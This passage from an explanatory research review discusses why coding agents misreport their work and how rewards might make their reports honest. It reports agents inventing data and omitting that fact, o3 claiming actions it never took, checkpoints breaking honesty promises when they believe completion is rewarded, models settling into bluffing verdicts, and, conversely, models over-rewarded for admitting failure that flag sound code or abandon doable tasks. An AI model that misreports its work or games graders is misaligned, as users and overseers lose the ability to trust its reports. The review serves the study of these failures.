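Omissions are also harder to remove through training than false statements. An agent that can't find a data file might invent a few rows, build its program around them and describe the program accurately. Every sentence in its report would match the log, but the user wouldn't know the data was missing. The reward would have to depend on both whether each claim is true and whether the report leaves out anything the user needs.

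### Whether training on execution feedback is the cause

False claims about running code were already a concern in 2025, when the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that described actions it had never taken. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. That explanation concerns graders that can mistake the appearance of success for actual success. A hidden test suite that ignores the model's closing message doesn't directly reward false claims.

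The best evidence that reinforcement learning changes honesty comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took an early and a late checkpoint from an o3 reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

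| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when the documents said that honesty was rewarded. Its behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, with a gap of 78 percentage points between conditions, compared with 16 for the early checkpoint. But Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises, not claims about completed work, and the training run wasn't designed to separate execution feedback from other influences.

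No published study seems to have isolated how execution-feedback training affects models' claims to have finished a task, so the link remains a hypothesis. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways the training could lead to false claims. Graders may reward a convincing appearance of completion, as OpenAI says happened with o3. Or the training tasks may be easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports. In that case, training can't distinguish an agent that aims to finish the work from one that aims to say it has finished, so the problem could persist even with a perfect code grader. The difference appears only when a later task is long or tedious.

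Researchers could test the hypothesis by saving many sessions just before the closing message. They would have the model write each session's message twice, once before training on hidden tests and once after, then compare both versions with the logs. Because the code and logs would be identical, any difference between the versions would have to come from how the model reports its work.

### Rewarding accurate reports

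Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer the clearest experiment on how large the reward for an honest verdict has to be. They trained two small models to judge short Python functions. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward b with no check on the answer, so a model earned b even when the function was buggy. To answer "buggy", a model had to give an input on which the function fails, and it earned r only if that input really exposed a fault.

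If a model's failing inputs work with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns p × r on average. To a first approximation, honesty should survive training when

p × r ÷ b > 1

For one of the models, p was 0.735 before training. If the reward for "correct" is 0.5, the reward for a valid failing input must exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.735 = 0.68.

The prediction held up well when Bottman and Oblomkov tested it with both code models, in four versions of a logic task and on mathematics problems where the model could decline to answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-constant bluffing. Most runs below 1 did, although some just below it recovered because training improved the model's honest attempts until they earned more reward than bluffing. When the reward for an honest verdict was random but had the same average at the start, runs below 1 ended in near-constant bluffing. Checking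 the evidence helped because it rewarded the model for getting better at finding evidence.

In some collapsed models, a simple readout of internal activity, fitted before the reinforcement learning, could still identify the true answer on one version of the logic task. This suggests that training changed the models' verdicts without removing their ability to tell the cases apart.

Too large a reward for reporting bugs caused the opposite error, in which the models called correct code buggy. At a reward ratio of 2, the code models recognised correct functions about as often as before training, but at a ratio of 3 they recognised only 45% and 52% of them. A coding agent rewarded too much for admitting failure could similarly learn to report failure when its work is sound, or to give up on tasks it could finish. This is an extrapolation, because these small models judged other people's code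 and didn't report on their own work.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were still misleading. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the training, so this figure doesn't show that the training failed. But a model that learns to admit when a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have finished.

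Checking reports against logs on a large scale would require an automatic detector, and current ones make mistakes. Yang and colleagues built one that caught 86.98% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, compared with 59.71% for a simpler prompt to the same model. It also wrongly flagged about 2.2% of sound claims. If these errors are independent, an accurate report with six claims, roughly the average number, would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. A penalty for each flagged claim could therefore teach an agent to report less. Training could also teach it to phrase false claims in ways the detector misses.

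A report can reach the correct overall verdict and still be inaccurate. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 122 final labels were correct, yet 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope. In another of its experiments, agents reported the facts correctly but didn't always reach the requested verdict. A reward for accurate reporting would therefore have to score the facts and the conclusion separately. Mohsin and colleagues' penalty for a wrong test verdict covers only whether the agent's test correctly accepts or rejects code.

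Yang and colleagues propose pairing the same finished work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one with too many reservations. All three should get the same score for the code, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the six changes the agent had made. An accurate correction would report those six and name the missing one. They say it remains untested whether training on such feedback would make reports more accurate without reducing progress on the task.
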